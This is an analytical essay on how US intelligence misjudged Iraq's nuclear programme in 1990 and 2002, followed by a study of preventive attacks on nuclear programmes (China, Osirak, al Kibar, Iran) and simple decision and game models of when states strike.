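American intelligence agencies made opposite mistakes about Iraq. In 1990 they missed a large effort to enrich uranium. In 2002 most of them reported that Iraq was rebuilding a bomb programme that had ended in 1991. The first mistake contributed to the second, because analysts who remembered it were determined not to repeat it.

### The programme that inspectors uncovered

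Iraq began a formal effort to enrich uranium in the early 1980s, around the time Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence failure for President George W. Bush, describes what followed. Iraq tried several methods at once, including gas centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve more sharply. By 1990 Iraq had built four centrifuges, two of them with foreign help and imported carbon-fibre rotors.

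In November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait, American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War of early 1991, they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq's programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization", and that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected.

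Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's military industries and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ordered officials to gather incriminating papers and equipment and hide them from the IAEA. In early summer 1991, inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to a large nuclear programme but not to all of its centrifuge work. It gave a fuller account only after Kamil defected in 1995 and many of the hidden papers reached the inspectors.

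Meanwhile, the inspectors were dismantling the programme. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), they had destroyed, removed or disabled most of the relevant facilities by the end of 1992. By early 1994 they had taken Iraq's highly enriched uranium and plutonium out of the country. When inspections stopped in December 1998, the agency was confident that it had missed no significant part of the programme, though it did not claim certainty.

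American analysts could have concluded from all this that inspections worked. They were more impressed by how much Iraq had hidden from them.

### A clock with no starting date

Through the 1990s the agencies assumed that Saddam wanted to restart the programme, but they could not tell whether he had. They estimated that once it restarted, Iraq would need five to seven years, with some foreign help, to make enough fissile material for a bomb. In October 1997 their joint committee on atomic energy found no firm evidence of a restart, but noted that six years had passed since the war and that the starting point for the estimate might be "in the past or future". Taken literally, this meant that Iraq might already have enough material for a bomb or might still be seven years away.

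Some informants described low-level theoretical research, while others said all nuclear work had stopped. After the inspectors left, the agencies worried that Iraq could cheat more easily, but in December 2000 they still saw no sign that it had taken major steps. Their view began to change a few months later, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes.

### What the 2002 estimate claimed

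In September 2002 several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate report, the request came during a debate about military action. To save time, the staff assembled the nuclear section mostly from papers the CIA and the DIA had already written.

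The finished estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), said that Iraq had neither a nuclear weapon nor enough material for one. Most agencies believed, however, that it had begun "reconstituting" its programme at about the time the inspectors left. The estimate gave three timelines:

| How Iraq gets its fissile material | When it could have a bomb |
|---|---|
| Buys or otherwise acquires it abroad | Several months to a year after acquiring it |
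| Enriches its own uranium | 2007 to 2009 |
| Enriches its own, gets suitable tubes in 2002 and has everything else it needs | 2005 to 2007, "a much less likely scenario" |

The first timeline was the most alarming, but it would have applied to many countries with competent engineers. The estimate's key judgements cited no evidence that anyone was about to supply Iraq with bomb material.

The second did not fit the agencies' own account. If Iraq had restarted its programme in December 1998 and needed five to seven years, it should have had enough material between late 2003 and late 2005. The official in charge of the nuclear section later explained that Iraq had begun "efforts" around 1999, but that the five to seven years should be counted from 2002. This gives the right dates, but few readers could have worked it out from the text. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on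 the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) called the timing "unclear and confusing".

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It agreed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain relevant skills and equipment. But it did not think the evidence amounted to "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a full programme. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb, because that would mean setting a completion date for "activities it does not now see happening".

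The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its programme but rejected the majority's main evidence, the tubes.

The estimate expressed only "moderate confidence" in its judgement that Iraq had no bomb but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), sounded more certain. It began "Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the secret text began "We judge that Iraq has continued". A month later the CIA made a similar change in its account of North Korea's bombs.

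### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor, and the spinning pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. The rotor has to be strong because it spins very fast. Iraq wanted tubes 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. United Nations resolutions barred it from importing tubes of that size made of such a strong alloy.

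On 10 April 2001 the CIA reported that the aluminium tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". It conceded that aluminium would be a step backwards from the steel centrifuges that Iraq had been ready to mass-produce in 1991, but pointed out that Iraq had succeeded with outdated technology before, when it used electromagnetic separation. After the surprise of 1991, the CIA found it plausible that Iraq would use tubes poorly suited to centrifuges.

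The Energy Department objected the next day. The tubes had about half the diameter of the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990, and analysts had seen no sign that Iraq was buying the other parts for so many machines. By 9 May, 17 months before the estimate, the department had put the correct explanation in writing. Iraq made an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, the Nasser 81, from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. It had declared this use to inspectors in 1996, when it still had 66,737 such tubes in stock.

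The CIA stood by its view, saying that the tubes matched a centrifuge the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The Senate committee found that they did not, because their walls were more than three times as thick as any of Zippe's and the tubes were more than twice as long. The CIA also relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, which thought the walls were too thick for a rocket. But the center's two rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, whose walls were just as thick.

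One CIA officer suggested checking the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

Tests showed only that the tubes could be made to work in centrifuges, and the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that they would enrich uranium poorly. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 war had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with the tubes to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. The estimate's figure of 25,000 machines for two bombs a year implies about the same number.

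The estimate also cited a test in which a contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute. At that speed, the wall of an 81-millimetre tube moves at about 254 metres a second. A centrifuge's capacity rises steeply with wall speed, so the contractors ran faster tests in January 2003. Their first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. After the CIA questioned the method, the contractors sent a correction, which the agency took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute, or about 382 metres a second. The Energy Department did not accept the new data either.

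Both sides also argued about the size of the order. The Army's analysts thought 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. But Iraq was making only about 10,000 rockets a year, so the order would have lasted six years. Building 60,000 centrifuges would have taken Iraq well over a decade, even at 20 a day. The CIA replied that Iraq habitually bought extra so it could discard defective pieces, which may have been true but would explain an order of almost any size.

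The estimate even cited the price of the tubes, up to $17.50 each, as a sign that the purchase mattered to Iraq's leaders. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department more, $19.27 each, for tubes made to looser standards.

Tenet, who still headed the CIA, told the Senate committee that he had not heard about the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began. Until then he could have given the president only the CIA's side.

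### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. One contained what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador with contacts in Niger, to find out more.

Wilson's trip did not settle the matter. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no uranium contract, but also said he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. Most American analysts thought this made the original reports more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it confirmed that Niger was unlikely to sell.

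The estimate said that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying" to buy uranium ore and yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. The Senate committee judged that this overstated the evidence. The State Department's bureau called the claims "highly dubious", but in the rush its comment ended up in an annex about the aluminium tubes. Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which inspectors checked once a year. It might have wanted a secret supply as well, but it lacked working centrifuges rather than uranium.

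On 9 October 2002, days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers on the supposed deal. The State Department's analysts soon suspected a forgery. The CIA waited several months to ask for copies and then did not examine them closely. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush said that, according to the British government, Saddam had recently sought uranium in Africa. The CIA had reviewed the speech and raised no objection to the line.

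The IAEA received the papers in February and quickly recognised them as forgeries. They had faulty letterheads, forged signatures and wrong official titles, and one cited a law that was no longer in force. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The day after the IAEA gave its verdict, the American government learned that France's initial assessment, which had looked like independent confirmation, was based on the same papers.

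### Magnets, machine tools and scientists

The estimate also cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which a centrifuge plant needs. These items also have ordinary industrial or military uses, and the Senate committee found no intelligence that Iraq meant them for nuclear work. Reports linked the magnets to a missile programme.

Many of the staff at the planned magnet factory had worked on electromagnetic separation before 1991, so the factory was a natural place to employ them. According to the estimate, they had worked on centrifuges, a mistake that the official responsible for the nuclear section later admitted.

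The estimate also said that Iraq had recently moved many of its nuclear scientists back to its atomic energy commission. The underlying reports showed that scientists worked there, but not that they had just arrived. The reports also described some management changes, which followed a government-wide order to replace anyone who had held a post for five years. Iraq had regrouped its old nuclear teams before 1998, while inspectors were still in the country. In one report from September 2001, an employee of the commission complained that the nuclear programme had been stalled since the Gulf War.

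The claim that Saddam had told the commission its responsibilities had doubled was based on a televised speech he gave to a mixed group of engineers. In the passage the estimate relied on, he was praising work on medicines.

### One assumption behind all the evidence

Each piece of evidence looked stronger to analysts who already accepted the rest. Iraq's purchases of magnets and tubes each made the other seem more suspicious. Both seemed more important because the scientists were still together, and a reported uranium deal suggested what it was all for. Analysts interpreted the evidence on the assumption that Iraq must be rebuilding its programme.

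Bayes' rule, which the Vela case introduced, shows that this reasoning counts the analyst's original belief twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1 that Iraq has a secret centrifuge programme. Iraq would order rocket tubes whether or not it had such a programme, so the order has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the odds should stay at about 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. But if the analyst uses those odds to conclude that the tubes are for centrifuges, and then counts the "centrifuge tubes" as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent.

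Analysts similarly treated Iraq's denials as a sign of guilt. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. But Iraq would have said the same thing whether it was guilty or innocent, so the denial was very weak evidence either way. The secrecy of the purchases was also poor evidence, because sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing any military goods, so it had to hide orders for rocket parts too.

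Even the Energy Department found the assumption hard to escape. It had rejected the tubes as evidence, so its case for a revived programme depended on the magnets, the scientists and the Niger reports. It was the only agency to give the Niger reports much weight. A former senior intelligence officer told the WMD Commission that the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

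### What inspectors found before and after the invasion

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made the tubes a main focus of their work. At the Nasser plant, they found 13,000 finished rockets made from older tubes of the same alloy. Many of the remaining old tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted a protective coating on the new ones.

On 27 January 2003 ElBaradei, still the IAEA's head, told the Security Council that the tubes appeared to be for rockets. He was firmer in his 7 March update, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, he said, the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He said that Iraq's industry had badly deteriorated and that the country would have struggled to turn the tubes into centrifuges even if it had wanted to. He also said that some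 questions about magnets remained open and that no inspection could remove all uncertainty.

American intelligence had produced assessments rejecting the agency's conclusions about the tubes and had sent most of them only to senior policymakers. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, confirmed the main findings. According to the WMD Commission's summary of the group's report, Iraq had not tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991, and its ability to do so had steadily declined. Saddam remained interested in resuming the work once sanctions ended. The team found two Iraqi contacts with Niger since 1998, neither about uranium. In 2001 a Ugandan businessman offered to sell Iraq uranium, but the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down because of the sanctions.

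Some of the team's findings fitted the rocket explanation badly. Iraq had asked for tubes made more precisely than its rockets seemed to need, yet just before the war it was accepting less precise ones made in Iraq. The investigators blamed frightened engineers, who had tightened the specifications to satisfy a demanding boss without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. The team also found 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, imported before 1990, that would have suited centrifuges better than the tubes, but Iraq was using them in its rocket work.

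### Explaining the mistake

The Senate committee reported in July 2004. Its staff tried to judge the estimate on the evidence analysts had in 2002, setting aside what investigators had learned since the invasion. They still concluded that the evidence did not support the claim of a revived programme and that the State Department's dissent was right. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported that the committee criticised the estimate as a whole for judgements that were "either overstated or were not supported" by the intelligence.

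The WMD Commission, reporting in 2005, was slightly less critical. It thought it "not unreasonable" to suspect that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but said that the suspicion had become a presumption. Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The commission criticised the analysis of the tubes most strongly, because their suitability for rockets was a technical matter that analysts could have looked up.

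Britain's inquiry, led by Lord Butler, also reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion, but said the government's published dossier had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. It disagreed with the Americans about Africa, calling the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium there "well-founded" because the claim rested on other intelligence about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999, not on the forgeries. The visit did take place, but the official said he had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad, and the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991.

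Tenet still stood by the estimate in August 2003 (*Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 2003). Another defender, quoted by ProCon, cited its judgment "with moderate confidence that Iraq did not have nuclear weapons". That judgment turned out to be right, but the forecast in the same sentence, that Iraq would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009, was wrong.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure produced the mistake, and the analysts it asked all denied changing their judgements. People rarely admit to doing so, however, and one analyst came close. The Energy Department analyst who helped to negotiate the estimate denied any pressure, but told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". A department can make that decision without being ordered to.

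Political pressure also cannot fully explain the mistake, because the CIA settled on its view of the tubes in April 2001, before the attacks of 11 September and well before the public debate about invading Iraq. Politics probably did more to prolong the mistake than to cause it. It left less time to write the estimate and made dissent risky. Officials also misdescribed the dispute. One told the New York Times in September 2002 that the best experts at laboratories such as Oak Ridge agreed with the CIA, when most of them did not.

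Another explanation is that Saddam wanted to look dangerous. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal to admit inspectors. This helps to explain why he didn't readmit them until 2002, but it explains much less about the nuclear estimate. By early 2003 Iraq was undermining any bluff to Iran about a nuclear programme by giving inspectors design drawings, purchase records and minutes of meetings to prove that the tubes were for rockets.

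The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the analysts' main conclusion was reasonable and that their chief fault was overconfidence. Saddam had lied about his weapons before, and he had endured years of sanctions that full cooperation might have ended, so the obvious inference was that he had something to hide. Jervis thought better methods would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the truth.

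Jervis is persuasive about chemical and biological weapons, since other major intelligence services also believed Iraq had them. He is less persuasive about the nuclear programme, because doubters inside the American government had much of the same evidence and interpreted it better. British intelligence also noted that nothing definitely linked the tubes to nuclear work. But even the State Department's bureau thought Saddam wanted the bomb, and it did not claim that he had abandoned the programme. In October 2002 the best available conclusion was that nobody had good evidence of a nuclear programme.

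### How much the nuclear claims mattered

The estimate cannot have started the move towards war, because senators requested it after the debate about military action had begun. It also did not describe an immediate nuclear danger. According to the estimate, Iraq would need at least five more years to make a bomb from its own uranium, or at least three in the unlikely case that everything went well.

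Nuclear weapons were nevertheless the most frightening part of the public case. In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. Because he would not wait for an explosion, he had to rely on evidence such as tubes and magnets, and on guesses about Iraq's intentions.

There would still have been a case for war without the nuclear claims. The estimate expressed more confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons than that it would get a nuclear one. American leaders also had other motives, including fear of another terrorist attack, Saddam's record of aggression and a wish to remove him that went back to the 1990s. The invasion also went ahead 13 days after ElBaradei reported that his inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme.

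The nuclear claims probably mattered more for winning support than for the decision to invade. Some members of Congress and many voters might have accepted further inspections if the only danger had been old stocks of nerve gas. But nobody can say how many would have, or whether they could have stopped the war.

| Question | Iraq before the 1991 war | Iraq in 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advance foreseen? | Only in part. American agencies expected a bomb in the late 1990s, but badly underestimated the programme. | There was no advance. The agencies forecast a bomb by 2007 to 2009 from a programme that had ended. |
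| Was the event detected? | No. Outsiders learned the scale of the enrichment effort only after the war. | There was no event. Most agencies mistook an order for rocket tubes for one. |
| Was it attributed? | The question did not arise, because the programme was on Iraqi soil. | Analysts knew who wanted the tubes but disagreed about what they were for. |
| Was the state's weapon status established? | Only afterwards. Iraq had no bomb, and it did not describe its programme fully until 1995 or later. | Not before the war. The agencies correctly said that Iraq had no bomb, but only the post-war search settled whether it had a programme. |
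| Did governments agree on it? | Broadly, but every intelligence service had underestimated the programme. | No. American agencies disagreed among themselves, and the IAEA found no evidence of a revived programme. |

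## Whether preventive attacks waited for a clear threshold

Preventive attacks have usually not waited for a clear threshold. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Iraq had no bomb and had not tested one, and there was no good evidence that it had a bomb programme. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which one state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The first was in 1942, before anyone had tested a nuclear bomb, when British commandos tried to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. None of the attacks in Fuhrmann's survey hit a country that had openly tested a bomb.

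Many of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons, so they are weak evidence about what makes a government start one. Iraq and Iran bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The more useful cases are those where a government considered attacking mainly because of the nuclear programme.

Signs of an approaching test have occasionally led states to consider an attack. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union asked the United States in the 1970s to help it attack one of South Africa's main nuclear plants, after it detected what looked like preparations for a test. Washington did not take up the idea. Even in that case, the signal came before the test, and it was misleading because South Africa had no bomb fuel for its device.

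### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy thought seriously about attacking China's nuclear plants. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces the planning through declassified documents. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities.

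Kennedy was reacting to a forecast, since China had not yet tested a bomb. American analysts knew little about China's programme and assumed that its first bomb would use plutonium. In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane from Taiwan photographed a heavily guarded site at Baotou, and the analysts took it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. The site was actually a plant for making nuclear fuel components and a uranium compound. China was getting its bomb fuel from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American officials thought that plant was too small to make weapons-grade uranium, because they estimated that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed. The Lanzhou plant was producing satisfactory highly enriched uranium by January 1964.

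As a result, much of the planning was about the wrong site, Baotou, which had no reactor. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington to propose a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. That autumn the Americans arranged for a Taiwanese U-2 to carry an infrared camera over Baotou to find out whether the supposed reactor was running, since a running reactor would be off limits to attack. The attempt failed.

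The armed forces were less eager than the White House. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to pressure China that ranged from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon, but General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called using overt force "unrealistic". In December they finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It required many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

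Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help or at least consent. His envoy Averell Harriman raised the matter in Moscow in July 1963, but Khrushchev showed no interest and said having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the most careful study of a possible attack. He had already argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. In April 1964 he concluded that an attack would probably delay China by only four or five years. He added that the United States might not know of all the important targets, that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that other countries would condemn an unprovoked attack. Better intelligence would have resolved only the uncertainty about targets.

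By late August satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in western China, and analysts judged that the site could be ready for a test within two months. But they did not expect a test before the end of the year, because they thought China lacked the plutonium. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson agreed the same day. He and his advisers kept open the possibility of attacking China's nuclear plants if war with China broke out, and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" for either country.

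On 29 September 1964 the State Department told reporters that a Chinese nuclear test might be near, and China carried one out on 16 October. American instruments detected it, and within days chemists found from the debris that the bomb had used uranium. The test was about as clear as a nuclear threshold gets, but the United States did not attack, much as NSC 68 had rejected war after the first Soviet test.

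The test would have come too late to serve as a signal in any case. Chinese workers had assembled the device on 19 August, nearly a month before Johnson's decision. After that, bombing Baotou and Lanzhou would have limited the number of later bombs but not stopped the first.

Talk of an attack continued after the test. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted one before China could deliver its weapons. That November, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said China's nuclear plants would be worth hitting if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. But Johnson avoided anything likely to start a war with China. In August 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union threatened Chinese nuclear facilities, though historians do not know whether it meant to act.

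### Osirak and al Kibar

Israel has twice destroyed a reactor that had not yet started running. In June 1981 its aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad. Iranian jets had slightly damaged it the previous September. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA was inspecting it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

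Begin was predicting the result of a long series of steps. Iraq would have had to start the reactor, make plutonium in it without the inspectors noticing or being able to stop it, extract the plutonium and then build a weapon. A test would have come years after the reactor began to run. Israel did not want to wait even until the reactor was running, because bombing it then could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

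Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and destroyed what most observers considered the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme. Analysts still disagree about whether it made an Iraqi bomb less likely. It removed one route to a bomb but may have encouraged Iraq to pursue another, uranium enrichment, which American intelligence largely missed before the Gulf War.

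Syria was building the second reactor, at al Kibar, with North Korean help. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities it would need to turn plutonium into a bomb.

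Bush refused to bomb the reactor. In his memoir, he says he told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would call the site part of a weapons programme. Fuhrmann quotes another passage, where Bush wrote that the Air Force could destroy the target, "no sweat", but that bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Few governments condemned the raid.

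Olmert and Bush had no serious disagreement about what the Syrian building was. A Syrian bomb would have been a far more direct threat to Israel than to the United States, so Olmert was willing to act on weaker evidence of Syria's plans.

Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria did not depend on a nuclear test, but the expected start of each reactor gave Israel a fairly definite deadline. A reactor is a large building in a known place, and intelligence agencies can try to predict when it will start. Starting the reactor would not have shown, though, whether Iraq or Syria would go on to build a bomb.

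### Iran since June 2025

Iran's programme had no such obvious moment, because it did not depend on one reactor. Years before the attacks on Iran, Fuhrmann named six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy. Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Iran had not tested a bomb, and that March American intelligence agencies had publicly repeated their judgement that it was not building one. It did have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as significant. IAEA inspectors had measured this stock, whereas analysts had once had to guess the size of North Korea's plutonium stock. The argument was about what Iran intended to do with the uranium. Israel's government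 said that Iran had begun moving towards a weapon and that little time remained.

Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, show how much room there was to disagree about Iran's position. They define the "nuclear threshold" as a stage at which a state without the bomb could make at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They acknowledge that analysts do not agree on how to define or measure this stage. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio thought enriching uranium to 60 per cent was enough to make a country a threshold state. Levite and Dalton require more, including work on a weapon and its delivery, a plan for finishing the job quickly, and an intention to stop short for the time being. Inspectors cannot measure that intention with instruments, as they can enrichment.

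Some Iranians encouraged the idea that their country was close to having a nuclear weapon. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared a nuclear weapon to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose. Such remarks may have been meant to deter an attack, but they could also have helped to justify one.

An attacker that waited for an Iranian test would have faced a country with material for several more bombs. It also might not have seen the last steps before a test, since much of the work on a weapon can be done in a small workshop. Before the June 2025 attack, inspectors knew where the enriched uranium was. For months afterwards they could not verify what had happened to it, so the attack left other governments less certain about Iran's capability.

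By July 2026 the United States and Israel had fought another war with Iran, known as Epic Fury. Levite and Dalton, writing after it, still counted Iran among the states that other countries had stopped from getting the bomb. But they warned that Iran and others might conclude from the war that being close to a weapon gives too little protection and that they need the weapon itself.

### A simple rule for when to strike

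In all these cases leaders had to act on a probability or not at all. The simplest rule for doing so is to strike if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the rival will arm, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of attacking. Suppose that L is 100 and C is 20, in any unit that measures harm. The attack is then worthwhile if p is above 20/100, so a 20 per cent belief is enough. If the expected loss doubles to 200, the required belief falls to 10 per cent. A government that thinks a rival's weapon would destroy it could therefore attack while believing that the rival will probably never build one.

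The rule assumes that an attack always works, and works for good. Real attacks miss targets, and the other side can rebuild. If an attack prevents only a share a of the expected loss, the rule becomes

p × a × L > C

so the belief it requires is C/(a × L). Retaliation raises C. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the answer changes.

| Loss (L) | Cost (C) | Share of loss prevented (a) | Belief needed to attack |
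|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | All | 20% |
| 200 | 20 | All | 10% |
| 100 | 20 | Half | 40% |
| 100 | 20 | A quarter | 80% |
| 100 | 60 | All | 60% |
| 100 | 60 | Half | None is high enough |

The last row resembles China in September 1964. American leaders were almost sure that China would get the bomb, but Robert Johnson had told them that an attack would delay the Chinese bomb by only a few years and might bring retaliation, so even certainty was not a reason to attack. A nuclear test raises p to nearly 100 per cent, but it also lowers a, because the bomb already exists, and raises C, because the rival may now be able to retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

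The rule also leaves out diplomacy. Suppose p is 60 per cent, so that doing nothing has an expected loss of 60, while an attack has a loss of 20. If negotiations have a loss of 5 and cut the probability to 10 per cent, their total expected loss is 5 + 10 = 15, which is lower than the attack's. The North Korean crisis of 1994 ended with a deal, at least for a time, although William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme.

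An attack can also raise p for the future, if it persuades the target that only a bomb will keep it safe. Nobody can measure L. Kennedy called a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone in his government had prepared a full analysis of what it would mean. Johnson later analysed it and concluded that China would be cautious, which made the case for an attack much weaker even though p had not fallen.

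### What predicts an attack

Individual cases can mislead, since historians choose the ones they find interesting. To look for a general pattern, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected data on every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically what made this more likely.

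They found three main factors that made states more likely to target a nuclear programme: a previous violent conflict with its owner, a highly autocratic owner, and very different foreign policy interests between the two countries. An attacker can know all of these long before a test. In his later survey, Fuhrmann adds that every actual attack on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although several democracies also worked on a bomb or considered one.

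In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. They concluded that states will accept substantial negative consequences if they consider the threat serious enough. In the rule's terms, a large L can outweigh a large C.

The estimated effect of past conflict is statistically significant but imprecise. Fuhrmann and Kreps put it at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirmed the calculation, but they did not check whether the result held under different assumptions.

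The data also have two limitations. The sample includes attacks made during existing wars, and countries already at war are bound to have a history of conflict. When a government considered an attack but did not carry it out, scholars can count the case only if someone left a record of it, so the sample probably over-represents open governments and older cases.

None of the three factors measures how clear the evidence was, so the study does not directly test whether clarity matters. It suggests that attackers care a great deal about who is building the bomb. Hostility alone predicted attacks on countries that were still years from a weapon, which we would not expect if attackers had needed a clear signal before acting.

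### How hidden arming can cause war

The argument about AGI assumes that uncertainty makes preventive war less likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, one state decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, and a rival decides whether to attack first. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the first state does not arm because it knows that arming would bring an attack, so the rival has no reason to strike. If the investment can stay hidden, the first state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

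The logic is easier to see in an example much simpler than their model. Suppose a state can arm in complete secrecy. Arming takes resources worth k, and the state gains G if nobody attacks. The state would always arm if its rival never attacked, but it would not arm if the rival always attacked, which would make the attacks pointless. So neither side can settle on one policy, and each must act unpredictably.

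The state arms with a probability q that leaves the rival indifferent between attacking and waiting:

q × L = C, so q = C/L

The rival attacks with a probability s that leaves the state indifferent about arming:

(1 − s) × G = k, so s = 1 − k/G

With L = 100 and C = 20 again, and with G = 10 and k = 4, the state arms 20 per cent of the time and the rival attacks 60 per cent of the time. Four out of five attacks hit a state that was not arming. If attacking becomes easier, so that C falls to 10, the state arms only 10 per cent of the time and nine out of ten attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro also conclude from their fuller model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to fall on a state that isn't arming.

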